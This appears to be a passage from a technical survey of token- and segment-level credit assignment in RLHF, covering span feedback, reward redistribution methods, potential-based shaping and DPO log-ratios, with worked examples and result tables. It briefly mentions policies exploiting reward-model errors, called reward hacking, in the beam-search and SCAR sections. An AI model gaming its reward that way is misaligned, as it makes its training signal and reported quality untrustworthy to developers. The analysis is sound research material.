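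Professional translators also rated the outputs. This comparison was between training with token rewards and training with xCOMET's standard whole-text score. On short texts, the two scored about the same. On a second test set with longer texts, token rewards led by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the lead grew with the length of the source text.

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained directly on errors that professional translators had marked, without reinforcement learning. They point out that not every token in an error span is wrong. Suppose a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity", and the tokenizer splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" is a mistake, because "guise" is the right continuation of "a blessing in dis".

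Their loss for an error span is −log(1 − p) multiplied by a weight for severity, where p is the probability of the entire span. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 and "guise" a probability of 0.99 after "dis". Applying the loss to each token separately would push down the raw scores behind these probabilities with strengths of 0.20 and 0.99, so it would mostly penalize "guise". Applying it to the span gives strengths of 0.20 and 0.002, because "guise" is already nearly certain after "dis" and lowering the probability of "dis" is the easier way to make the span improbable.

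Another version applied the same kind of loss to the complete translation if it contained any error. On MetricX, where lower is better, span-level training scored 2.88 for English–German and this version scored 3.16, but for Chinese–English the scores were nearly equal, at 3.97 and 3.99. Much of the English–German gain came from using the marks to exclude all text after the first error, since a better model would rarely need to continue from that error. Training only on the error-free translations and human references scored 2.95, close to the full method.

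### Span feedback as instructions for a rewrite

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to produce better text instead of a reward. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, following the annotator's reasons. The researchers then trained the same model on each pair of consecutive versions, with the later version as the preferred response.

In comparisons by human judges, this policy earned an Elo rating of 1634, while a policy trained on ordinary choices between two responses earned 1465. The 169-point gap corresponds to the first policy winning about 73% of the time against the second. Most of the gain does not seem to depend on small, local differences between the paired texts, since training on pairs of the original and the final rewrite gave 1612, close to the 1620 from an equal number of single-edit pairs.

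The rewritten responses contain improvements that might be absent from both sampled responses in an ordinary comparison, so this method has an advantage whether or not the span feedback helps. A fairer test would include rewrites made without span feedback. Because the edits were small, direct preference optimisation sometimes made the policy collapse, and the researchers had to use a variant of it.

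### Segment scores learned from whole-response verdicts

Other researchers kept ordinary preference labels and changed only the unit that the reward model scores. Yin and colleagues used PPO to compare several units, including their own segments, which begin wherever the next token is hard to predict. The table gives win rates in percent on two sets of test prompts, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

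| Unit | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 25.11 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |

Segments did best throughout, but the result depended on how Yin and colleagues rescaled the scores. They trained the reward model on the average score of a response's segments, but PPO adds the scores up, so a response with more segments can get a higher total. They therefore subtracted from each score the typical score of a segment at the same relative position, then divided by the typical spread. Without rescaling, Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval result fell from 31.05 to 19.64, well below its result with the whole-response reward.

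In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each sentence by how much it changed a running score, as in the toxicity experiment. If every sentence counted equally, the intermediate scores would cancel when the changes were added, leaving an ordinary whole-response model. They therefore multiplied each change by a learned weight, which depends on how closely the model's internal representation of the text so far resembles that of the complete response.

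The sentence-level reward model picked the better of two responses 80.7% of the time on the RewardBench test set, compared with 78.0% for a whole-response model and 76.4% for a token-level one. Most of the improvement was on reasoning questions. A policy trained on the sentence rewards beat one trained on whole-response scores in 58.5% of comparisons, but in only 51.4% after adjusting for length.

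Qiu and colleagues also took an ordinary reward model, scored the text at the end of each sentence, and used the changes in score as rewards. These rewards added up to the same total as a single score at the end of the response, yet the resulting policy seems to have been much worse. Their own policy beat it 76.5% of the time. If reward-to-go is the multiplier, each token is weighted by the final score minus the running score before its sentence. The running score therefore acts as a baseline, which reduces noise if it is accurate and adds noise otherwise. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward model's training, which used only finished responses. Perspective did not have this problem in the toxicity experiment, because it can classify text of any length.

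Yin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used a whole-response model to score segments. Training lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 14.39%.

### Whether tokens are too small to score

The usual argument for units larger than tokens is that a token often has no meaning by itself. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that token-level rewards may be noisy. People judge a response by its claims, its tone and whether it follows instructions, which are properties of sentences or longer passages. Dividing such a judgment among hundreds of tokens requires more detail than the label contains, and the extra detail may be the reward model's errors.

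Small units do not limit what a reward can express, but it is unclear whether a reward model trained on judgments of complete responses can learn sensible values for single tokens. The token-level model of Qiu and colleagues did worse than a whole-response model at choosing between responses. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, token rewards clearly beat whole-response rewards with Llama 3 but not with Phi-3-mini.

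Chen and colleagues tested their argument on Gemma 2 9B by dividing a whole-response score among sentences, among tokens, or first among sentences and then among the tokens in each. Dividing it only among tokens made early training less stable under aggressive settings, as they had predicted. The combined method beat whole-response PPO in 53.0% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

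When the same judge compared the finished policies, the combined method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token-only version by a smaller margin, 48.6% to 41.6%, so these verdicts do not favour sentences over tokens. With a reward model as the judge, the sentence-only version did better against the combined method than the token-only version did. However, token-only training ended with a higher reward than sentence-only training, so the advantage of sentences in this experiment was mainly that training was steadier at the start.

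## Dividing a whole-response score among its tokens

Reward redistribution divides a judge's score for a complete response among its tokens, without new labels. A single score at the end does not show which tokens earned it, so dividing it might make training faster or steadier. The sentence rewards in the detoxification experiment are one example of redistribution. Some ways of dividing the score bias the updates, although researchers often present redistribution as having no drawbacks because it does not change which policy is best under the training objective.

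### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. One safe method is to choose any function F of the state, called a potential, and add to each step

γ × F(next state) − F(current state)

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Without discounting, γ = 1 and the added reward is just the change in F. Over a complete response the intermediate values cancel, leaving

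F(complete response) − F(prompt)

If F is zero for every complete response, only −F(prompt) remains. This term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. With γ below 1, the factor in front of F(next state) makes the discounted terms cancel in the same way.

Without the condition on complete responses, training can count the final score twice. This happens if a developer keeps the usual final score and also adds the changes in a reward model's running score, because those changes sum to the final score, apart from a constant. Counting the score twice has the same effect on the optimum as halving the KL coefficient β. Redistribution avoids the problem by replacing the final score instead of adding to it.

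Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for every citation could lead a policy to add useless citations. A potential-based version would subtract the bonuses by the end of the response. Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

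### Equal totals give equal objectives

In language model fine-tuning without discounting, any division that preserves each response's total score leaves the objective unchanged for every policy, even if a token's share depends on text written after it. The shaping theorem does not cover this case because such a share is not a function of the state.

This guarantee concerns which policy is best. It does not ensure that training gets there, or that the updates point in the right direction.

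### Whole-response labels do not determine the split

Suppose a judge gives the two-word film review "never boring" a score of 2. The three redistribution methods below could divide the score as follows.

| Method | never | boring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Change in running score | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the total score, so all three divisions fit any set of whole-response comparisons equally well, and collecting more comparisons would not help choose among them. Adding 5 points to the first token of every response and subtracting 5 from the last would also leave every prediction unchanged.

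*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the shaping theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. It also gives a framework for analyzing how a second source of data can reduce ambiguity about the reward. Marks on individual spans would be one such source here.

The most useful split also depends on the policy. If the policy almost always writes "boring" after "never", then "never" largely determines the outcome and should get most of the credit. If the policy writes "exciting" as often as "boring", the choice of "boring" matters more. Labels on finished reviews do not show how likely each continuation was, but sampling several continuations from the policy gives an estimate.

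### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using numbers that the reward model has already computed. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each position combines information from other positions using attention weights. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), works as follows:

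1. The reward model reads the complete response and computes its score at the last position.
2. The program takes that position's attention weights in the last layer and averages them over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 over the response.
4. Each token receives its weight times the score.

In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give "never" 1.4 points and "boring" 0.6. Developers can also choose to redistribute only a fraction c of the score and leave the remaining 1 − c on the last token.

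Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. This penalizes correct sentences in a bad answer and rewards false ones in a good answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The experiments compared ABC with ordinary PPO, which puts the whole score on the last token, and with an even split of the score across all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

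| Task | Policy | Score at the end | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. An AI judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to ordinary PPO's in 69.3% of comparisons.

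The even split serves as a control because it adds no information about which tokens matter, yet in dialogue it achieved 86% of ABC's gain. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to about 150 tokens, ordinary PPO often became unstable, while every method that spread the reward remained stable. They did not tune the settings extensively, so better settings might also have stabilised ordinary PPO.

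One likely reason is PPO's λ parameter. At λ = 0.95, the final score reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a direct weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The rest of the signal must come through the value network. Spreading the score gives each token some reward nearby, even if the shares are uninformative.

Chan and colleagues also found that ABC greatly reduced the value network's error. Part of that reduction is automatic, because the network has less reward left to predict as the response goes on.

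### Changes in a reward model's running score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added.

A reward model that reads from left to right has an internal state at every position. RED applies the model's output layer to each state to get a score, then rewards each token by the change in score. This requires little extra computation and no retraining of the reward model. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. Subtracting the prompt's score does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, since it is the same for all of them.

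Suppose the reward model gives 0 to an empty review, 0 to "never" and 2 to "never boring". RED then gives all the credit to "boring".

Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions from the Nectar dataset. The table shows the average score the reward model gave their answers to test questions.

| Base model | Before PPO | Score at the end | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
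| Llama 3 8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.01 | 4.16 | – | 4.50 |

RED had the highest score each time, and ABC did worse than giving the whole score to the last token. For LLaMA, GPT-4's judgments also favored RED. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of cases and preferred the starting model's in 20.5%. For ordinary PPO, the figures were 33.5% and 31.5%.

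With Llama 3, however, RED led the starting model by 13 percentage points and ordinary PPO led it by 12.5, despite the large difference in their rewards. On summaries, too, RED raised Llama 3's reward slightly but did not improve its results with GPT-4.

The paper also reports gains with RLOO, which are harder to explain. Standard RLOO bases every token's multiplier on the total reward, so how that total is split among tokens makes no difference. The prompt-only remainder also cancels, because it is the same for all responses in a group. Any real gain must therefore come from a version of RLOO that uses the separate token rewards.

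In one RLOO experiment, LLaMA was trained on half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harm score. Redistributing this reward among the tokens raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised harm from 0.85 to 2.05. The combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.11, even though redistribution preserves the training objective.

Li and colleagues also tested how precise the split has to be. They added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards. But such noise averages out, so the test provides little evidence about systematic errors in the split.

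### Shapley values

A word's effect on a score can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, accounts for this by averaging each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to segments of a response. It estimates the score of an incomplete set of segments by blanking out the others and running the reward model on what remains.

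Suppose "never" alone scores 0, "boring" alone scores −3, and the complete review scores 2.

| Order of adding | Change from "never" | Change from "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| "never" first | 0 | 2 |
| "boring" first | 5 | −3 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a review says that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2, while some tokens in the complaint receive negative rewards. ABC gives much of the credit to tokens near the end, including the final full stop.

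An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, which is about a million scores for 20 segments. Cao and colleagues use an approximation, the Owen value, which arranges segments into groups and treats the other groups as blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of segments. Larger segments also save time. Over 1,000 training steps on a model with 1 billion parameters, scoring single tokens took 48 GPU hours and scoring phrases took 7. Each method was run once, and their rewards were similar.

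The table gives the average test rewards reported in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's developers.

| Task | Score at the end | Even split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

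AI judges preferred SCAR's responses to those of ordinary PPO 61.2% of the time for summaries and 56.3% for dialogue. Against ABC, the rates were 60.3% for summaries and 54.9% for dialogue.

The gain in reward on summaries looks much larger than the gain in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a constant lead of 2.75 points would mean winning 94% of comparisons. Some of the extra reward may therefore come from exploiting the reward model's errors.

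The dialogue results also conflict with the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues used the ABC study's code with the same kind of policy and reward model, but ABC and the even split scored below ordinary PPO. ABC scored about 6.6 in both studies, while ordinary PPO scored 5.78 in the ABC study and 6.93 in Cao and colleagues' study. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies measured reward at different stages, but how much redistribution helps seems to depend heavily on how well the baseline is working.

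### When a split biases the updates

Reward-to-go leaves out rewards from earlier tokens. This causes no bias if those rewards depend only on the text before the current token, because they then act as a baseline.

OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the standard proof that a token's update can leave out earlier rewards. The proof treats each reward as a function of its own step, so it assumes that earlier rewards don't depend on the current token or later text. If they do, their contribution may not average to zero, and leaving it out can bias the update. *On the “Causality” Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) gives a more explicit derivation by averaging over the possible texts up to each point.

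RED meets the condition because each reward depends only on the text up to its own token. Li and colleagues call these rewards non-Markovian, meaning they depend on more than the current state, because the formula also uses the previous text. But the current text already includes the previous text, so the condition still holds.

ABC does not meet the condition. Suppose that after "never" the policy can write either "boring" or "bad", with these results:

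| Review | Score | Weight on the second word | Reward for "never" | Reward for the second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never boring | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| never bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second word's reward-to-go is higher for "bad", so the updates favour "never bad", although "never boring" has twice the score. Much of the score for "never boring" was assigned to "never", which the policy had already written, so it doesn't count towards the choice of "boring". A baseline doesn't help because it is the same for both choices. More samples don't help either, because the average update is wrong. With a weak enough KL penalty, training would move towards the worse review.

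To prove that ABC preserves the best policy, Chan and colleagues take F to be the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. This is not a valid potential when responses are sampled, because a potential can have only one value for each state. At "never", F would have to equal 1.4 if the next word is "boring" and 0.2 if it is "bad".

They note that a policy that always picks the most probable token has only one completion for each state, and they suggest taking expectations when sampling. But the method bases rewards on the sampled response, not on an expectation. Their conclusion about the best policy still holds because dividing the score preserves each response's total, although the usual update does not follow the objective's gradient.

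Shapley values can even favour a response with a negative score over one with a positive score. Suppose "exciting" alone scores 3 and "never exciting" scores −2. The same calculation as before gives "never" −2.5 and "exciting" +0.5. After "never", the updates therefore favour "exciting" (+0.5) over "boring" (−0.5). This happens because half of the interaction between the two words is assigned to "never", so the second word's reward leaves out that half.

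SCAR's proof correctly shows that the totals are unchanged, but it does not address this problem. Cao and colleagues redistributed 80% of the score in two of their experiments and all of it in the third. At 80%, both words in this example would receive zero. Leaving more of the score at the end of the response would restore the right order. Treating "never boring" as one segment would too, although interactions between segments could still cause bias.

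Splitting a score evenly among tokens can bias training towards longer or shorter responses. Suppose a response scores 1 whether it stops after 50 tokens or 100. If it stops at 50, the end-of-sequence token there has a reward-to-go of 1/50, or 0.02. If it continues to 100, the token at position 50 has a reward-to-go of 51/100, or 0.51. The updates therefore favour the longer response even though it is no better. With negative scores, they favour the shorter one.

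The positive results for ABC and SCAR show that such biases do not always prevent learning, but the experiments did not measure the biases. A direct test would average many updates computed from reward-to-go and compare the result with the average of updates that use the total score at every token. Using the total would remove the bias, but redistribution would then have no effect, because the basic policy gradient would be the same for every split.

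### Discounting

Redistribution also changes the objective if training discounts later rewards. Suppose a 100-token response has a score of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The discounted return from the first token is 0.37 if the whole score is placed on the last token, 0.63 if it is spread evenly, and 1 if it is placed on the first token. A policy could then increase its return by producing responses whose rewards come earlier, without improving their total scores.

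The shaping theorem holds with discounting only if the added reward includes the factor γ, which is missing from a simple difference between two scores, as in RED. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by setting γ = 1, and Li and colleagues calculate their total without discounting.

### Scoring incomplete text

Zhang points out that partial texts lie outside the reward model's training data and presents SCAR as a solution, but SCAR also has to score incomplete texts, with blanks where segments are missing. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that the method may not suit checkers that evaluate only a final answer.

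Bad intermediate scores make RED's updates noisier but don't bias them. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar reward fail, which suggests that RED's favourable results may not carry over to every reward model. In SCAR, errors in scoring fragments also change the rewards for earlier segments in ways that depend on later text, so they can add to the bias.

### Sentences first, then tokens

The sentence-to-token method of Chen and colleagues avoids fragments by replacing one sentence at a time with alternative versions and scoring the complete text again. It works in two stages:

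1. For each sentence, a regression relates the changes in meaning to the changes in score. A bargaining formula then turns the results into positive shares of the total. The formula is meant to keep one prominent sentence from taking nearly all the credit.
2. Within each sentence, a small network gives the tokens positive weights that add up to 1. The network trains together with the policy.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the resulting policy won 51.5% of comparisons against ABC's and lost 38.0%. Against SCAR's, it won about 48% and lost about 43%.

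Because the shares are positive, every sentence's reward has the same sign as the total, as in ABC. A false sentence in a good answer still receives positive credit. In practice, the method uses the shares to adjust the multipliers in PPO instead of assigning separate rewards.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward, which scores one step of a solution. Their method, P2T, estimates how much the step's score would change if a padding token replaced each token in turn. A gradient calculation approximates all these changes at once. Each token then receives

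step score × (1 + 0.5 × the token's share of the total influence)

Every token receives the step's full score plus a bonus, so the score is not divided among the tokens. The tokens in a 20-token step with a score of 0.8 receive 16.4 points in total, so the guarantee about equal totals does not apply.

Adding P2T to GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven maths benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. The comparison model received only an outcome reward, so the gain includes the benefit of having step scores at all. The researchers also tried giving a smaller reward to tokens that lowered the step's score, but this worked less well than ignoring whether a token raised or lowered the score.

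### Different rewards for different tokens

When a response has several rewards, each may depend on different tokens. A database query can have the right format and run without errors but return the wrong result. Adding the rewards for format, execution and correctness together and giving every token the same credit would also reward the tokens that caused the wrong result.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use the information behind each check to decide where its credit should go. For a query, this information is the required format, the database's error message and a reference query. Their method, MRTPO, handles each reward separately:

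1. It adds all the checkers' information to the prompt and computes the policy's probabilities for every token of the response it has already written.
2. It removes the information for one reward and computes the probabilities again.
3. The distance between the two sets of probabilities at token t is that token's relevance, q_t.
4. It multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by (1 − b) + b × q_t / (average q).

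The setting b controls how strongly a token's credit depends on its relevance. At b = 0.5, a token with five times the average relevance has a weight of 3, and an irrelevant token has a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response keeps the same total credit for each reward.

In one example, a query reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone". Most of the penalty falls on that name and the selected columns, while the credit for correct formatting goes mainly to the format tags. Some tokens in a response can therefore receive positive credit while others receive negative credit, which is not possible when a single score is split among tokens using attention weights.

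The error message and reference query also contain information that the reward does not, so the method can use them to choose between splits that add up to the same total.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately but gives all tokens the same credit. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
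| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |

MRTPO and GDPO begin with the same advantage for each reward, so comparing them is a good test of how the placement of credit affects results. MRTPO's gains are modest but consistent. The clearest is for database queries with the larger model, where its lead of 1.6 points is several times the variation between training runs. With the smaller model, GDPO's results varied by more than MRTPO's lead.

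MRTPO weights advantages instead of giving rewards at different times, so it does not lose credit that went to earlier tokens. Its updates can still be biased because the weight may depend on which token the policy sampled, and with such a weight, the baseline's contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. Keeping part of the credit uniform limits this effect, much as leaving part of the score on the last token does in ABC and SCAR.

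## Token scores read from a model's own probabilities

Token scores can also come from comparing two language models, without dividing up a judge's score. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The score is positive if training made the token more probable in that context. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and several methods derived from it are based on this log-ratio. On-policy distillation uses a similar ratio between a teacher model and its student.

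### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, DPO minimises

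−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a lead of u points. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the log-ratio in place of the network's score.

### From the response to the token

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token. The log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. This is true of any two models, and we can't tell from it what a single token's log-ratio means.

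Rafailov and colleagues found an interpretation by solving the token-level decision process with the KL penalty included. Let r(s_t, y_t) be the reward for token t. Let V*(s) be the highest average of future rewards minus KL penalties that any policy can reach from state s. The best policy then satisfies

β log( π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the penalised objective. When the terms are summed over the response, the intermediate values of V* cancel and the final one is zero. The scaled log-ratios therefore add up to the total reward minus V*(x), which equals β log Z(x) and is constant for a given prompt.

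The derivation assumes that:

- appending a token has only one possible result, and later rewards are not discounted
- both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end
- raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula
- the policy is the exact optimum for the reward

A policy trained on limited data meets the last condition only approximately.

Rafailov and colleagues call the log-ratio equivalent to the original token reward because the two differ by potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential. Both rank complete responses the same way and have the same optimal policy, but their values can differ at every token. If a judge's whole score is assigned to the last token, the original reward is zero everywhere else, while the log-ratios may be large from the first token.

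Whole-response labels leave the split between tokens open, yet DPO arrives at a particular split. The extra constraint is that the probabilities at each position must add up to one. When the whole reward R comes at the end, this constraint gives

V*(s) = β log( average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations of s )

For each token before the end, the scaled log-ratio is the change in this quantity. The log-ratio therefore depends on how the reference model would have continued the text, and a different reference model or β would give the same token a different score.

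### A worked pair

Suppose a prompt asks whether a tomato is a fruit, and raters prefer "Yes, botanically." to "Yes, obviously." The probabilities below are invented, and the full stop counts as the end of the response.

| Response | Token | Reference model | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Both | , | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Preferred | botanically | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
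| Preferred | . | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Rejected | obviously | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.61 |
| Rejected | . | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.38 for the preferred response and −1.48 for the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the implied rewards are 0.69 and −0.74. The difference of 1.43 corresponds to an 81% probability that a rater picks the preferred response.

"Yes" adds the same amount to both responses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The full stop has a different score after each adverb because each token's score depends on the text before it.

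### Is DPO holistic or token-level?

DPO uses whole-response labels, but the reward it implies is a sum of token scores, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Its training assigns credit more coarsely than that reward would allow. The gradient gives every token in the preferred response the same multiplier, β(1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently gives to the raters' choice. Every token in the rejected response gets −β(1 − p). In the example, the multiplier is 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10, for both "botanically" and the full stop after it.

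The shared opening receives both multipliers in the same context, so they cancel. After the first difference, a single pair does not show which word decided the preference. Training can identify that word only by averaging over many pairs, much as RLOO does with its uniform advantages. DPO training produces the token log-ratios but never uses them individually, so whether they locate good and bad tokens is an empirical question.

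### Whether the ratios locate errors

Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters identified the altered words and changed little elsewhere. Useful token-level credit would follow this pattern, but a few examples are not enough to estimate an error rate.

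They also tested the running sums of the scores with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Their theory implies that searching for text that a DPO policy gives high probability amounts to searching for text with high reward, including the KL penalty. Keeping five partial responses raised the policy's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, a common sign of reward hacking.

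Over tokens sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.51. A mildly negative score is therefore not evidence that a token is bad. DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses for the same reason, because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, which makes them typical of its output.

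### Log-ratios as rewards for PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, train a DPO model and then use its log-ratios as rewards for PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token

β₁ log( π_dpo(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) − β₂ log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

The second term is the ordinary KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from a whole-response reward model. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama 3 8B, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

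| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, log-ratios at each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, log-ratios added up at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, log-ratios added up at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| PPO with log-ratios as shaping only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

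The three RTO versions give every response the same total reward, so comparing them is a good test of how rewards should be placed across tokens. Finer placement did better. In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the log-ratios from the final token's reward, so that the total was the reward model's score alone. The results barely changed. Most of the gain therefore came from the timing of the rewards, and little from DPO's score for the complete response. As in the toxicity experiment, the earlier rewards must have compensated for errors in PPO's value network.

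RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If responses are ten tokens long, the vocabulary has two tokens, and an ideal policy would choose the best response at least half the time, a learner given only total scores may have to try all 1,024 responses, while one given token scores needs to try at most four. But the proof assumes the learner has the true token scores, whereas RTO has to estimate them from whole-response preferences. The theorem therefore does not show that these preferences contain the extra information that true token scores provide.

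### Selecting and weighting tokens

Log-ratios can also determine which tokens to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, train a small "oracle" model with DPO and use it to score every token in a preference dataset. They then train a larger policy on only the top-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the bottom-scoring 30% in each rejected one.

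With oracles of about 1 billion parameters, the selective method had the highest Arena-Hard win rate for all five policies tested. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B it reached 15.5%, compared with 13.5% for DPO and 14.7% for SimPO. SimPO is the closer comparison because it also adjusts for length and needs no reference model. In maths and coding, the selective method led in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

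Their tests of weaker oracles are better evidence that the scores carry information, because only the choice of tokens changed. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, using an oracle with 1.4 billion parameters led to a win rate 9.15 points higher than using one with 70 million. The smaller oracles gave most tokens similar scores. Oracles trained on less than 40% of the data left the smallest LLaMA policy worse than before training, and the larger policies needed oracles trained on even more data.

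*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) instead took the weights from an outside judge, GPT-4o, which scored each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. The loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by the combined score of its sentence and compares the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst of the rejected one.

On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO scored 30.3% with Qwen2-7B and 27.0% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 29.4% and 25.9% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so chance could explain either difference, although 2D-DPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. Using helpfulness alone gave 29.8% and 26.7%, so the other four criteria added half a point at most. These gains are small given the thousands of extra judgments GPT-4o supplied.

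### Implicit process rewards

The same formula can produce token scores from labels that only mark final answers as correct or incorrect. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model so that its log-ratios, summed over a complete solution, predict whether the solution is correct. The individual log-ratios then score tokens or steps, which makes the model an implicit process reward model.

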